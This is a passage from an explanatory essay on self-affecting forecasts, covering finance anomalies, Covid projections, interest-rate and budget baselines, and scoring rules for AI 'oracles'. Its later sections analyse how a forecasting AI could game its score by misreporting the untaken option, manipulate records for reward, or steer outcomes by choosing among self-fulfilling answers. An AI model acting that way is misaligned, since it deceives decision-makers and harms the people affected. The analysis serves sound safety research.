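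The timing supports the doubters more directly. Chen and colleagues looked at the kinds of ratio that had best predicted returns between 1963 and 1980. The returns from these showed no average decline from 1981 to 2004, but after 2004 they were only 40 per cent of the original level. In a separate test, the researchers allowed for a general drop in all returns after 2004. For predictors that the original studies had not explained as a reward for risk, the fall in returns after the end of those studies' data then disappeared, although the estimate is imprecise. These results suggest a market-wide cause, such as the spread of the internet and computerised trading. People who read the research may still have contributed, since some of the best-known studies of these patterns appeared only in the 1990s and 2000s.

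Chen and colleagues also tested whether readers leave a return alone if it is payment for risk. Predictors that the original studies explained by risk lost about 71 per cent of their returns, compared with 42 per cent for the rest. The risk group had only 36 predictors, so the difference between the groups is uncertain, but that group's returns clearly fell. Either the studies mistook pricing errors for risk or the risks changed. An oracle's owner therefore shouldn't count on a predicted return surviving publication just because a theory of risk explains it.

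Little of the return remains in more recent data. In *What Useful Alphas?*, Chen and Welch (2026) studied about 200 published predictors and measured the median portfolio's monthly return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| | Up to 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 48 | 19 |
| Larger companies only | 26 | 7 |

Even modest trading costs would wipe out a return of 7 basis points a month. In the price-impact model, λ is high for small companies because a little buying moves their prices a lot, but trading costs keep n low. The predictable return can therefore last longer in small companies, even though their prices are easier to move. Chen and Welch conclude that investors' trading has eliminated the patterns in larger companies, and they name both publication and better trading technology as causes. Their comparison of periods can't separate the effects of the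 two.

*Why and how systematic strategies decay* has the same difficulty. A study's publication year explains 30 per cent of the variation in how much its pattern weakened, measured by return relative to risk. Patterns from later studies weakened more, but this could be because traders now respond more strongly or because researchers now have to search harder and so find more patterns that arose by chance. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) likewise cautions that a falling return does not prove that investors have crowded into a strategy.

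The most plausible explanation is that reading and cheaper trading worked together. Publishing a pattern has little effect if trading on it costs more than it earns, but when costs fall, the same article can attract far more money.

### The same studies in other countries

Investors in Frankfurt and Tokyo can read the same journals as investors in New York. In *Anomalies across the globe*, Jacobs and Müller (2018) compared how 241 predictors of stock returns performed in 39 markets between 1980 and 2015. In the United States, the average monthly return fell from 74 basis points in the period the original studies covered to 47 between that period and publication, and to 29 after publication. They found no reliable decline after publication in any of the other 38 markets. The average return there was 37 to 48 basis points in the original period and 42 to 56 after publication, depending on how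 they combined the markets.

Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading keep money from moving between national markets. They tested this by comparing large companies and predictors that had worked about equally well in the United States and abroad. In one such comparison, returns fell by 76 to 82 per cent in the United States and by 25 to 38 per cent in other major markets. Most of the foreign declines in these tests were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the pattern fits the price-impact model, in which readers affect prices only if they can trade on what they have read. A forecast published worldwide may have a large reading gap in one country and almost none in another.

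Most researchers found their predictors in American data, so a pattern that was only luck should not have worked abroad in later years. Jacobs and Müller found that foreign returns in those years were about two-thirds of the original American ones. They conclude that most of the patterns were real and that American traders caused even the decline before publication.

A 2018 study by Linnainmaa and Roberts, which Jacobs and Müller discuss, reached a different conclusion. It tested 36 accounting patterns in the years before and after the original data and found returns about 60 per cent lower in both periods. Readers can't explain the lower returns in the earlier years, because the research did not yet exist. Luck is the better explanation for those 36 patterns, and the disagreement shows how much the estimated effect of reading depends on which patterns researchers choose.

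### AI forecasts and the missing experiment

All this evidence comes from academic articles, and there is less evidence about AI forecasts. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) reports that trading on an AI agent's daily forecasts earned more than ordinary market returns would explain. That result shows how good the forecasts were, but it doesn't show whether publishing them moves prices. If the profits continued, the simplest explanation would be that little money was following the forecasts, as with the single trader who bought at $100. If thousands of funds used the same agent, the price-impact model predicts that most of the profit would disappear.

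None of these studies compares randomly erased answers with published ones, because journals choose which findings to print and nobody withholds any at random. Instead, they compare different years, different countries, or published patterns with unpublished ones, and these also differ in other ways. The studies also measure returns, so a large decline in returns after publication doesn't show that a forecast of the price level would have been wrong.

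An oracle's owner could run the missing experiment by recording each share's price on the day after the answer and again three months later. The owner could then measure the reading gap in price levels from the final prices, and the gap in returns from the change between the two dates. Noise would make the gap in returns hard to detect. If three-month returns on single shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the owner erases 100 of 1,000 forecasts, the standard error on the difference in returns is about 2.1 points. That is small enough to detect the loss of a 20 per cent return, but McLean and Pontiff's estimate of the effect of publication is only about 0.56 points over three months. To make that twice the standard error, the owner would need about 57,000 independent forecasts. Diversified portfolios would require far fewer, because the good and bad luck of individual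 companies largely cancels out.

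## Policy forecasts that assume no response

Governments and central banks often control part of what they forecast, unlike the trader who bought shares on an oracle's forecast and had no say in whether the company won its contract. A finance ministry that expects a deficit can raise taxes, and a health ministry that expects an epidemic can close schools. Their forecasters therefore have to assume something about what their employers will do, and they often assume that their employers will take no new action.

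A forecast that assumes no response is different from a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it, though the two are easily confused. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new disease would kill 500,000 people if everyone carried on as normal. If nobody reads a new forecast, 200,000 die, because news from abroad still frightens many people into staying at home and ministers close some schools on advice they already have. If the forecast persuades ministers to act two weeks sooner, 120,000 die.

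| World | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Nobody responds to the disease | 500,000 |
| People respond, but without this forecast (the unread world) | 200,000 |
| People respond to this forecast as well (the read world) | 120,000 |

Write n for the number of deaths if nobody responds. With c for the unread world and r(o) for the read world, as before,

r(o) − n = (c − n) + (r(o) − c).

Here the total response saves 380,000 lives. People would have saved 300,000 of them without reading the forecast, so the reading gap is the remaining 80,000.

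Either 500,000 or 200,000 could answer the question "How many will die if we do nothing new?" An erasure-trained oracle gives 200,000 because its forecast includes the default action.

### The Imperial College projections

*Report 9*, published by Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, is the best-known forecast of what would happen if nobody responded. They simulated the spread of Covid-19 through households, schools, workplaces and the wider community in Great Britain and the United States. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and that 0.9 per cent of infected people would die.

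"Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand", published by Imperial College London in March 2020, predicted that 81 per cent of people would catch the disease if there were no control measures and people didn't change their behaviour on their own. Great Britain had about 65 million people, and the paper estimated that 0.9 per cent of those infected would die, so multiplication gives roughly 470,000 deaths. The full simulation gave 510,000 for Great Britain and 2.2 million for the United States, not counting extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals.

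The team also simulated several possible responses. Mitigation would slow the epidemic without stopping it, while suppression would bring case numbers down and keep them low. In the suppression scenarios, the government starts social distancing, and in some scenarios also closes schools, when weekly admissions of Covid patients to intensive care pass a set threshold. It lifts these measures when admissions fall to a quarter of that threshold.

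| Assumed response in Great Britain | Deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 510,000 |
| Best mitigation policy, for about three months | about 250,000 |
| Isolation of cases, household quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000 to 98,000 |
| Isolation of cases, distancing for everyone and school and university closures | 12,000 to 53,000 |
| All four suppression measures | 8,700 to 39,000 |

The suppression figures cover two years, and their ranges come from varying the number of weekly intensive-care cases that would trigger the measures, from 60 to 400. The measures would be burdensome, because distancing would have to be in force for at least two-thirds of the time until a vaccine arrived.

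The projections were very useful for choosing between mitigation and suppression. Ministers could see which responses each figure assumed, and they had the power to order those responses. The choice also didn't depend on the exact number of deaths. Even under the best mitigation policy, patients would need about eight times as many intensive-care beds as Britain could provide, so mitigation would exceed hospitals' capacity unless the team had overestimated peak demand more than eightfold.

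The 510,000 figure was less suitable for estimating how many lives a stay-at-home order would save. Ferguson and colleagues thought it highly likely that people would change their behaviour without government orders, but they didn't estimate deaths in that case. In the invented epidemic above, a minister who compared the new policy with the world where nobody responds would credit it with saving 380,000 lives, when the true figure is 80,000. An error of that size could matter a great deal to anyone weighing a policy's benefits against its social and economic costs, which *Report 9* deliberately left out.

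### How people behave without orders

Later research supports the expectation that people protect themselves without being told to. *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany* separates the effect of government measures in 2021 from that of voluntary precautions. When the researchers removed the voluntary precautions from their simulation, huge waves of infection followed. It took both the precautions and the government measures to keep transmission below critical levels.

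The researchers warn against relying on the exact numbers. Their simulation removes voluntary precautions but keeps the government's measures at their actual strength and timing, although a government facing a much larger wave would have acted differently. A forecast that removes one response and holds the others fixed can easily describe a world that would never occur.

Sweden provides a cruder comparison. Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021) note in *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* that Sweden relied more than other countries on voluntary measures, and that Sweden and the UK had among the worst death rates in Europe. Swedes were still responding to official advice, so Sweden doesn't show what people do when they hear no forecasts.

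Neither study measures what people in Britain did in the days before the first orders. They make a large voluntary response plausible, but we can't estimate from them how far below 510,000 it would have kept deaths.

### Judging a warning after people act on it

*Report 9* predicted 510,000 deaths from Covid-19 over a whole epidemic in Great Britain if nobody responded. People did respond, including with a lockdown, so comparing the prediction with recorded deaths doesn't show how wrong it was. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* gives 45,130 deaths in England by 1 June 2020, about an eleventh of the predicted number. That count also leaves out the rest of Great Britain and everything after the first few months of the epidemic.

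The same study shows how strongly deaths may depend on the response. Its model, which closely reproduces the observed total, gives about 12,000 deaths if England had introduced its measures a week earlier and about 3,100 if two weeks earlier. Nobody observed these outcomes, so the estimates can't prove that *Report 9* was right. But if they are even roughly correct, the number of actual deaths is very weak evidence of how accurate a projection that assumed no measures was.

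*The role of models as a decision-making support tool* compares projections by several Israeli teams with what happened. For the first wave, one team projected 46,772 deaths, and 289 people died. The paper describes this as overestimation. But unless the team had assumed the precautions that Israelis took, those precautions account for part of the difference, and the two totals don't show how much.

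The second wave is a better test. The teams' projections of confirmed cases matched the 319,921 that Israel recorded, but two of the teams projected two to three times as many critically ill patients as there were. People's precautions can't easily explain the overestimate, because they would have reduced cases too. More likely, the teams overestimated how often an infection becomes severe, although better treatment or younger patients could also have contributed.

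Checking a model's parts in this way is usually more informative than checking its total. For *Report 9*, researchers can ask whether 0.9 per cent of infected people died and whether each infected person passed the virus to 2.4 others at first. *The coronavirus response*, a critical review of the British models, likewise examines the assumptions behind the Imperial simulations. It describes the report's main comparison as a "without-and-with interventions" format, with dramatic differences between the two. Those differences depend on what each measure is assumed to do, so examining these assumptions is a sensible way to criticise the report.

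A warning that people heed should often look wrong afterwards. Holtman points out that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want self-defeating predictions. The flood warning that led a town to build a barrier was one of these. But people can also use this reasoning to defend a bad forecast. Someone who predicted five million British deaths could claim that the lockdown prevented them, so a forecaster who makes this defence still needs to give evidence that the danger was real.

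### Forecasts with a constant interest rate

Central banks face a similar difficulty every few months. They raise interest rates to reduce inflation, but to decide whether to raise them, they need an inflation forecast, which depends on the interest rate.

For many years the usual solution was to assume that the interest rate would stay where it was. *The Interest rate conditioning assumption*, a 2005 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, reports that most of the central banks that had published their procedures did this, including Sweden's Riksbank and, most of the time, the US Federal Reserve. The Bank of England did so from its first *Inflation Report* at the end of 1992 until May 2004.

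A small invented model shows how such a forecast works. Inflation is 2.5 per cent, the bank's target is 2 per cent and its interest rate is 4 per cent. Write π for inflation and i for the interest rate. Next year's inflation is

π + 0.5 × (2 − (i − π)).

The real interest rate, i − π, is what borrowers pay after inflation. If it is 2 per cent, inflation stays the same. If it is lower, people borrow and spend more, and inflation rises.

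A central bank forecasts that inflation will be 2.75 per cent next year if it holds its interest rate at 4 per cent. Its inflation target is 2 per cent, and each extra point on the interest rate lowers next year's inflation by half a point, so the bank should raise the rate by 1.5 points to 5.5 per cent. Inflation will then be 2 per cent, and the forecast will have been wrong by 0.75 points. It was still very useful, because the bank knew which interest rate it assumed and how much a change in the rate would affect inflation.

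The assumption is more misleading over longer periods. In the model, rising inflation reduces the real interest rate, which raises inflation further. If the bank kept its rate at 4 per cent, inflation would reach about 3.1 per cent after two years and 5.8 per cent after five. No bank with a 2 per cent target would allow this, so the five-year forecast describes a policy that could not last. A trade union that read it as a prediction of actual inflation might demand pay rises to match inflation that the bank intends to prevent.

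Critics also object that a constant-rate forecast can be inconsistent. If traders expect interest rates to rise, the currency may already be stronger and long-term loans already more expensive. A forecaster who uses today's exchange rate and loan costs but assumes that the bank's rate never changes is then combining the effects of an expected rise with an assumption that there won't be one. The bank can't tell how much of the effect of higher rates the forecast already includes. Publishing the forecast makes the inconsistency worse, because above-target inflation at a constant rate strongly suggests that the rate is about to rise.

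### Why central banks changed the assumption

These problems are hardest to ignore when a central bank already plans to raise its rate. In a later paper with the same title, Goodhart (2009) explains that many central banks planned steady increases between 2004 and 2006, and that around this time forecasts shifted towards assuming the path that financial markets expected. Britain dropped the constant rate in its forecast of August 2004. New Zealand, followed by Norway and Sweden, instead used the path that its own central bank expected to choose.

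A forecast based on market expectations can be just as useful as a constant-rate one, but it must be read differently. Suppose traders in the example expect a rate of 4.5 per cent. The forecast for next year is then 2.5 per cent inflation, half a point too high, so the bank should raise its rate one point further than traders expect, which is again 5.5 per cent. If traders already expect 5.5 per cent, the forecast is on target, but only because it assumes the bank will raise its rate that far. A careless reader might take it as a reason to leave the rate at 4 per cent, which would let inflation rise to 2.75 per cent.

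A forecast based on the bank's own plan is the closest of the three to a plain forecast, and it suits a household deciding whether to take out a mortgage. The bank can use it to predict whether its plan will work, but the forecast alone doesn't show what would happen without the plan.

An erasure-trained oracle has the same limitation. If the bank would raise its rate to 5.5 per cent without reading the oracle's answer, the oracle's prediction of 2 per cent inflation includes the effect of that rise. Officials who mistake it for a constant-rate forecast will leave the rate alone and miss their target.

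*The Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Interest Rate Assumption for Central Bank Forecasts* found hardly any significant differences in accuracy between forecasts based on different interest rate assumptions at the Bank of England and Brazil's central bank. In theory, forecasts based on a central bank's own expected path for interest rates should be the most accurate, and forecasts that assume a constant rate the least.

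Simple arithmetic makes this result less surprising. Suppose the actual interest rate usually ends up half a point away from the constant rate assumed in the forecast. In the invented model, that changes next year's inflation by only a quarter of a point. If other surprises typically cause errors of one point, the average squared error rises from 1 to about 1.06, which would be very hard to detect in a few dozen forecasts. A bank may therefore be unable to choose between the assumptions by comparing their accuracy records, and it has good reason to choose the one its readers are least likely to misunderstand.

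### Budgets under current law

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) gives Congress nonpartisan estimates of what laws cost. Its baseline projects federal spending, revenue and debt over the next ten years, assuming current laws generally stay the same. In slides explaining the baseline, CBO (2021) states that the projection "is not a forecast of future budgetary outcomes".

The February 2026 baseline in CBO (2026) is based on trade policy as of 20 November 2025 and, for the budget projections, laws as of 14 January 2026. CBO then forecasts the economy under those policies and calculates revenue and spending. It projects a deficit of $1.9 trillion for 2026 and a rise in federal debt from 101 to 120 per cent of the country's annual output by 2036.

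*An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) explains that CBO doesn't predict how Congress will amend the law, but that its estimates do allow for how people respond to policies. If Congress adopts a new farm policy, for example, CBO estimates how farmers will change their crops.

Congress mainly needs the baseline to judge proposed laws. Suppose the deficit will be $1,900 billion under current law and $2,000 billion if a bill passes, so the bill costs $100 billion. Now suppose CBO thought the bill had an 80 per cent chance of passing and included that chance in its baseline. The baseline deficit would be $1,980 billion, passing the bill would seem to cost only $20 billion, and rejecting it would seem to save $80 billion. The more likely a bill was to pass, the cheaper it would look. CBO gives a similar reason on its website for not predicting what Congress will do, saying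 the resulting analysis would be hard to interpret and less useful.

An erasure-trained oracle would make this mistake if Congress used its forecast as a baseline, because it predicts what Congress would probably do without seeing the oracle's answer. Its forecast of the actual deficit might be more accurate than CBO's but less useful for estimating what a bill would cost.

*Current Services Estimates*, a chapter of the President's 2027 budget, says the White House's baseline can also be used to point out future problems if policy doesn't change. A lawmaker who sees a forecast of debt rising to 120 per cent of output can vote to change the policy.

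### When the assumed law does not last

The current-law assumption is least realistic when everyone expects the law to change. Many of the tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were temporary, so CBO assumed in its earlier baselines that they would end. In July 2025 Congress extended them and added new tax breaks, in a law that CBO estimates will add $4.7 trillion to deficits over ten years. Anyone who treated the earlier baselines as forecasts was counting on revenue that the government was never very likely to collect.

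Higher tariffs had the opposite effect, reducing projected ten-year deficits by $3.0 trillion in the February 2026 baseline. Immigration policy added $0.5 trillion, so the three changes together produced a net increase of $2.2 trillion. The total ten-year deficit rose by only $1.4 trillion, so other changes must have lowered it by about $0.8 trillion. Comparing only the totals would hide how much policy had changed in a single year.

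The tariff assumption was doubtful from the start. On the day CBO released the baseline, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the Supreme Court was about to rule on the tariffs. CBO doesn't predict court rulings, so it assumed the tariffs would stay in place. Little more than a week later, the court struck down the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law. Those tariffs had accounted for 41 per cent of customs duties the year before, according to Roll Call's *Court ruling puts federal revenue forecast on shaky ground* (2026).

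In March, Fortune (2026) reported CBO's estimate that losing these tariffs would add $2 trillion to deficits between 2026 and 2036. But the government also responded to the ruling. It first used a temporary power that expired in July, then introduced tariffs under another part of the same trade law. By August, CBO expected the new tariffs to recover a substantial share of the lost revenue, but not all of it (Fortune, 2026). A forecast that simply added the $2 trillion to the February baseline would still have assumed no response, because it would have left out these replacement tariffs.

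The change was already visible in the 2026 deficit. *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026* (2026), from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a research group, reports that CBO had raised its estimate of that deficit from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion. Tariff revenue was about $250 billion lower than expected, and higher revenue from income and payroll taxes offset part of the loss.

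A bond investor in February 2026 would have done better with an erasure-trained oracle, which would have had to allow for both the ruling and the replacement tariffs. The investor could also have used the alternative scenario that CRFB (2026) published alongside its analysis of the February baseline. In that scenario, the court strikes down the tariffs, Congress extends temporary tax cuts and revives expired health-insurance subsidies, and debt reaches 131 per cent of output in 2036, compared with 120 per cent in the baseline. Showing both figures makes it much harder to mistake the baseline for a prediction.

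### Separating bad forecasts from broken assumptions

CBO checks its projections every year and tries not to count the effects of later laws as errors, because the projections aren't meant to predict new laws. It adds its estimates of what those laws would cost to the old baseline and compares the result with the actual budget. Any mistake in the cost estimates therefore counts as part of the projection error.

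The effects of changes that a president makes without a new law are harder to remove, and CBO normally counts them as forecast errors. The 2025 tariffs were so large that CBO's accuracy report for that year (CBO 2026) also gave results without customs duties. In June 2024, CBO had projected $76 billion in duties for 2025, but the government collected $195 billion.

| January 2025 projection for 2025 | Actual deficit compared with the projection |
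|---|---|
| Including customs duties | $101 billion smaller |
| Excluding customs duties | $13 billion larger |

Almost all of the forecast error came from the tariff assumption, which turned out to be false. The adjustment is approximate, because tariffs also affect income and company taxes, and errors in different parts of the budget can cancel out. It is still a much fairer measure of CBO's forecasting than the unadjusted figure.

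*Report 9* is harder to adjust because hospitals have no record of how many deaths a lockdown prevented, whereas the Treasury records customs revenue. Researchers have to estimate the number of deaths prevented with a model of the epidemic, which may share the assumptions they want to test. Randomly erasing some of an oracle's answers would allow a direct check on questions that come up often, but a pandemic would give the oracle's owner only one outcome to compare.

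## Asking about the world in which the answer is read

*Report 9* gave ministers a separate death toll for each policy they might choose. This is a conditional forecast, which makes one prediction for each action people might take. It still applies after people read it, because the figure for suppression describes what happens if ministers choose suppression, whatever led them to choose it. An oracle can also account for its readers' reactions by looking for a single number that stays correct after publication, or by reporting a range.

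### One forecast for each action

Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij set out a theory of conditional forecasts in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. In their Covid example, a high forecast leads to social distancing that keeps cases low, and a low forecast lets cases rise, so no single forecast can come true. The forecaster could instead give two figures, a 100 per cent chance of many cases without distancing and a zero per cent chance with it. Policymakers would then choose distancing, few cases would follow, and the forecast would be correct.

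This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the decision about distancing, so once we know the decision, the forecast makes no further difference. Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that, knowing only which things can influence which, we can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists exactly when its conditions block every route from the forecast to the outcome. If a route stays open, there is a possible world with the same routes in which every forecast makes itself false.

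A forecast that is conditional on the reader's decision can often still affect the outcome in other ways. A bank that predicts loan defaults could make a separate forecast for each interest rate, which would account for the defaults that higher rates cause. But customers may also rearrange their finances to look safer, and Kehrenberg and colleagues consider that problem harder to fix. The founder in Heitzig's example has a similar problem, because her chances "if you go ahead" still depend on how much money investors provide after reading the forecast. The oracle could also make its forecasts conditional on the investors' decisions, but the number of forecasts doubles with each yes-or-no decision and reaches 1,024 with ten.

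A conditional forecast also doesn't predict which action people will take. Ministers don't need an oracle to tell them which policy they will choose, but a hotel owner planning for the summer needs that prediction. She would have to weight the figure for each policy by the chance that ministers choose it, and that chance may depend on the forecast they have read.

### Treatments that nobody tries

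An erasure-trained oracle can also give conditional forecasts, but only for actions that somebody takes when its answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an untested treatment. Suppose a doctor asks for the chance of recovery on each of two drugs, and the true chances are 50 per cent on drug A and 25 per cent on drug B. If doctors always prescribe drug A when they have no answer, the automatic scorer never receives a result for drug B, so the oracle gets the same score whether it puts the chance of recovery on drug B at 25 or 95 per cent.

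Tossing a coin between the drugs in every erased round solves this. The oracle's average score becomes

½ × (score of the drug A forecast) + ½ × (score of the drug B forecast),

and an honest figure gives the best result in each half. If the owner erases one answer in a hundred, about one patient in 200 gets the worse drug by chance.

Letting doctors choose in the erased rounds would not work as well. They might reserve drug B for mild cases, and the oracle would then learn to predict good outcomes for patients on drug B. The proof by Boeken and colleagues assumes that nothing hidden affects both the choice of action and the outcome. This assumption would probably fail for the pneumonia patients with asthma, because the few whom doctors send home by default are likely to be the healthiest.

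### Misreporting the option that nobody chooses

Without erasures, the forecasts determine which drug patients get, and this can reward a dishonest forecaster. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010), who studied forecasts made for a decision-maker. In the two-drug case, doctors prescribe whichever drug has the higher forecast. If the forecaster honestly announces 50 per cent for drug A and 25 per cent for drug B, doctors prescribe drug A and the average squared error is 0.25.

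Now suppose the forecaster announces 20 per cent for drug A and 25 per cent for drug B. Doctors prescribe drug B, the forecast for that drug is right, and the average squared error is 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² ≈ 0.19. The score improves because recovery on drug B is easier to predict. Half as many patients recover as would have on drug A, but nobody discovers that the figure for drug A is false because nobody takes it.

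Switching to another ordinary scoring rule doesn't help in general. Boeken and colleagues prove this for any rule under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can outscore a perfect forecast of a hard one. If honest forecasts lead people to choose the action whose outcome is hard to predict, a forecaster can get a better score by misreporting. This can happen even when the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, so a forecasting problem can have a single correct answer that doesn't get the best score.

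An erasure-trained oracle avoids this problem, because the choice of drug in its scored rounds depends on a coin flip or the doctors' habits. For published forecasts, Boeken and colleagues offer two remedies.

The first remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, for example by the share of patients who recover. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) showed that a correct forecast then always earns the highest expected payment, if readers take the action that looks best and the forecast has no other effect. But some incorrect forecasts earn just as much, because announcing 90 per cent for drug A leads to the same prescription as announcing 50 per cent. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a bonus for accuracy, which they keep smaller than the difference in value between any two actions. The drugs' recovery rates differ by 0.25, so a bonus of at most 0.2 can't make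 it worthwhile to steer doctors to drug B.

The second remedy removes the reward for choosing easy events. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the average squared error is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p).

The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the dishonest forecaster gains by reducing it. Boeken and colleagues propose penalising only the first term. Nobody knows p, but the recovery rate p̂ among n patients who got the same drug and the same forecast gives an estimate of the penalty,

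(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂) / (n − 1),

which equals (p − f)² on average. If four out of ten patients recover after a forecast of 50 per cent, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/9, or about −0.017. A single estimate can fall below zero, but the errors cancel out over many groups of patients.

The table compares the rules for three pairs of forecasts. Higher numbers are better for the forecaster in every column, and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − squared error).

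| Forecasts for drugs A and B | Drug prescribed | Ordinary accuracy score | Recovery rate | Recovery rate plus bonus | Accuracy score without the unpredictable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 25% (honest) | A | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 20% and 25% | B | −0.19 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 90% and 25% | A | −0.41 | 0.50 | 0.62 | −0.16 |

Rewarding recoveries plus a bonus is the only rule here that gives the honest forecast alone the highest score. But setting the bonus requires knowing beforehand how far apart the actions are, and the rule leaves the forecast for the rejected drug unchecked. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can guarantee correct figures for rejected actions if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, and Boeken and colleagues extend this result. A reader can therefore trust the recommendation and its forecast, but not the size of its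 advantage over the alternative.

Rewarding an oracle for results has a more serious drawback when the oracle is very capable, because it gives the oracle an incentive to influence what happens. That is harmless if the oracle can affect recoveries only through the choice of drug. But if it could also persuade hospital staff to alter the records, it would get a higher reward by doing so. Erasure training is meant to remove rewards of this kind.

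The second remedy gives the oracle no stake in whether patients recover, but it needs at least two outcomes for each action, so it can't score a forecast about a single pandemic. In the drug example, the honest forecast also ties with the one that sends patients to the worse drug, so the oracle neither gains nor loses by misleading the doctors.

Giving a few patients the other drug at random breaks the tie. If one patient in ten gets it, the false figure of 20 per cent for drug A worsens the forecaster's average score by 0.1 × 0.3² = 0.009. Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed a related method in 2011, which divides each score by the probability of the action taken. The score for a drug that one patient in ten receives is then multiplied by ten, so the forecaster can't improve the score by making that drug less common. Each of these methods requires people to sometimes take an action that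 looks worse according to the forecasts.

### Why a self-consistent answer usually exists

Boeken and colleagues' second remedy also works for a single published forecast, if some forecast would come true. In the bank-run example, the newspaper's AI would incur no penalty for any of the three self-consistent answers (10, 60 and 90 per cent).

As Heitzig recounts, Grunberg and Modigliani proved in their 1954 reply to Morgenstern that a correct public forecast exists under general conditions, and Herbert Simon proved the same that year. When the forecast is a probability o, the event has some true probability r(o) once o is announced. Since r(0) can't be below zero and r(1) can't be above one, the difference r(o) − o is at least zero when o = 0 and at most zero when o = 1. If the difference changes continuously with o, it must equal zero for some o, and that forecast is correct. The 1954 papers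 used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

The proof requires the reaction function to be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. The town that builds a flood barrier does not meet this condition, because its risk drops suddenly once the forecast passes 0.15, and no forecast matches the risk that results from it. The possible answers must also lie within fixed limits. Without such limits, a share could always end up a dollar above the price the oracle announces, and no announced price would be right.

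If the town's chance of building instead rose steadily from zero after a forecast of 0.14 to 100 per cent after a forecast of 0.16, the reaction function would be continuous, and a forecast of about 0.156 would be accurate. But the town would then have only about an 81 per cent chance of building, so this forecast, like the one that led to half a barrier, would serve it worse than the inaccurate forecast of 0.6.

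### Choosing among several correct answers

In an example from Bengio and colleagues, every forecast within a wide range is self-consistent, so an oracle can steer an object without ever making an inaccurate forecast. The object moves one place left or right at each step. The chance that it moves right equals the published forecast that it will, as long as the forecast is between one quarter and three quarters. If the oracle always announces three quarters, the object moves right three times out of four, and after 100 steps it is on average 50 places to the right of where it started. If the oracle always announces one quarter, it is on average 50 places to the left.

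Heitzig thinks the real danger is this freedom to choose, not the influence itself. When several answers would come true, the question alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should give, and a capable system could learn to favour some outcomes over others, such as worlds that are easier to predict. In the bank-run example, the quadratic rule scores 10 and 90 per cent equally, so a very slight bias of this kind could decide whether the bank probably survives or probably fails.

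### Retraining until the forecasts stop changing

Machine-learning researchers usually find self-consistent answers by retraining. A developer publishes forecasts, collects the outcomes, trains a new model on them and publishes again. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), who started the current research on performative prediction, call a model performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data that its own use produces, so that retraining doesn't change it. For a forecast of an average, a stable answer is also self-consistent.

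The fictional company earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast. If an oracle announces 6, the company earns 7.8, so after retraining the oracle announces 7.8. The company then earns 8.88, which becomes the next answer, followed by 9.53 and 9.92. Each round removes 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 10.5, and after eight rounds the answer is within 0.1 of it.

Retraining works here because raising the forecast by 1 raises the profit by only 0.6. For the flood town, retraining alternates endlessly between 0.6 and 0.05. This happens even when the town's reaction is continuous and a self-consistent answer exists, because the reaction is too steep. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that retraining reliably reaches a stable model only if the scoring rule and the reaction both behave smoothly enough. They also note that there may be several stable models. Which one the developer reaches can depend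 on where the retraining starts.

A stable model is not always the most accurate one available. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces. In Armstrong's simulation with four oracles, announcing −2 is stable but has an expected squared error of 1. An answer just below −2.5 leads to an outcome near −3 with no random variation, so it misses by about 0.5 every time. Its squared error of about 0.25 is the lowest possible apart from the cheat. An oracle that minimizes error would therefore publish this answer even though its own calculations show that the answer is wrong.

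A model's stability is also much easier to check than its optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can test stability by retraining the model once on the data it produced. To test optimality, the developer has to know how well every other model would do if people used it instead.

Conditional forecasts can avoid this cycle. Boeken and colleagues show that the first round of training gives an answer that later rounds will not change, provided that the forecast affects the outcome only through people's actions and the records contain enough examples of each action.

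### Reporting a range

Heitzig proposes that the oracle should report a set of values when several might come true. In his startup example, announcing a 10, 80 or 90 per cent chance of success makes that figure correct, although 80 per cent is unstable because any small deviation from it grows. The founder's question gives no basis for choosing among the three, so an oracle that picks one makes a decision about her future.

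It is harder to say what makes a set correct. We could require only that the true probability lies inside the set after people hear it. But the set containing only 10 per cent and the set containing only 90 per cent both pass this test, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The full range from zero to 100 per cent also always passes, but it is useless.

Heitzig therefore uses a stricter test. Readers who hear a set of values may narrow it down, perhaps because they trust only the lower half, and then act as if that had been the answer. Write C for the reported set and f(C′) for the true probability if people act on some part C′ of it. The set is strongly self-consistent if

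C = {f(C′) : C′ is a part of C}.

The set C must contain every probability that could result from narrowing the answer to a subset of C, and no other values. These subsets include the empty set, which stands for an oracle that declines to answer. Every acceptable set therefore includes the probability that results when people receive no information.

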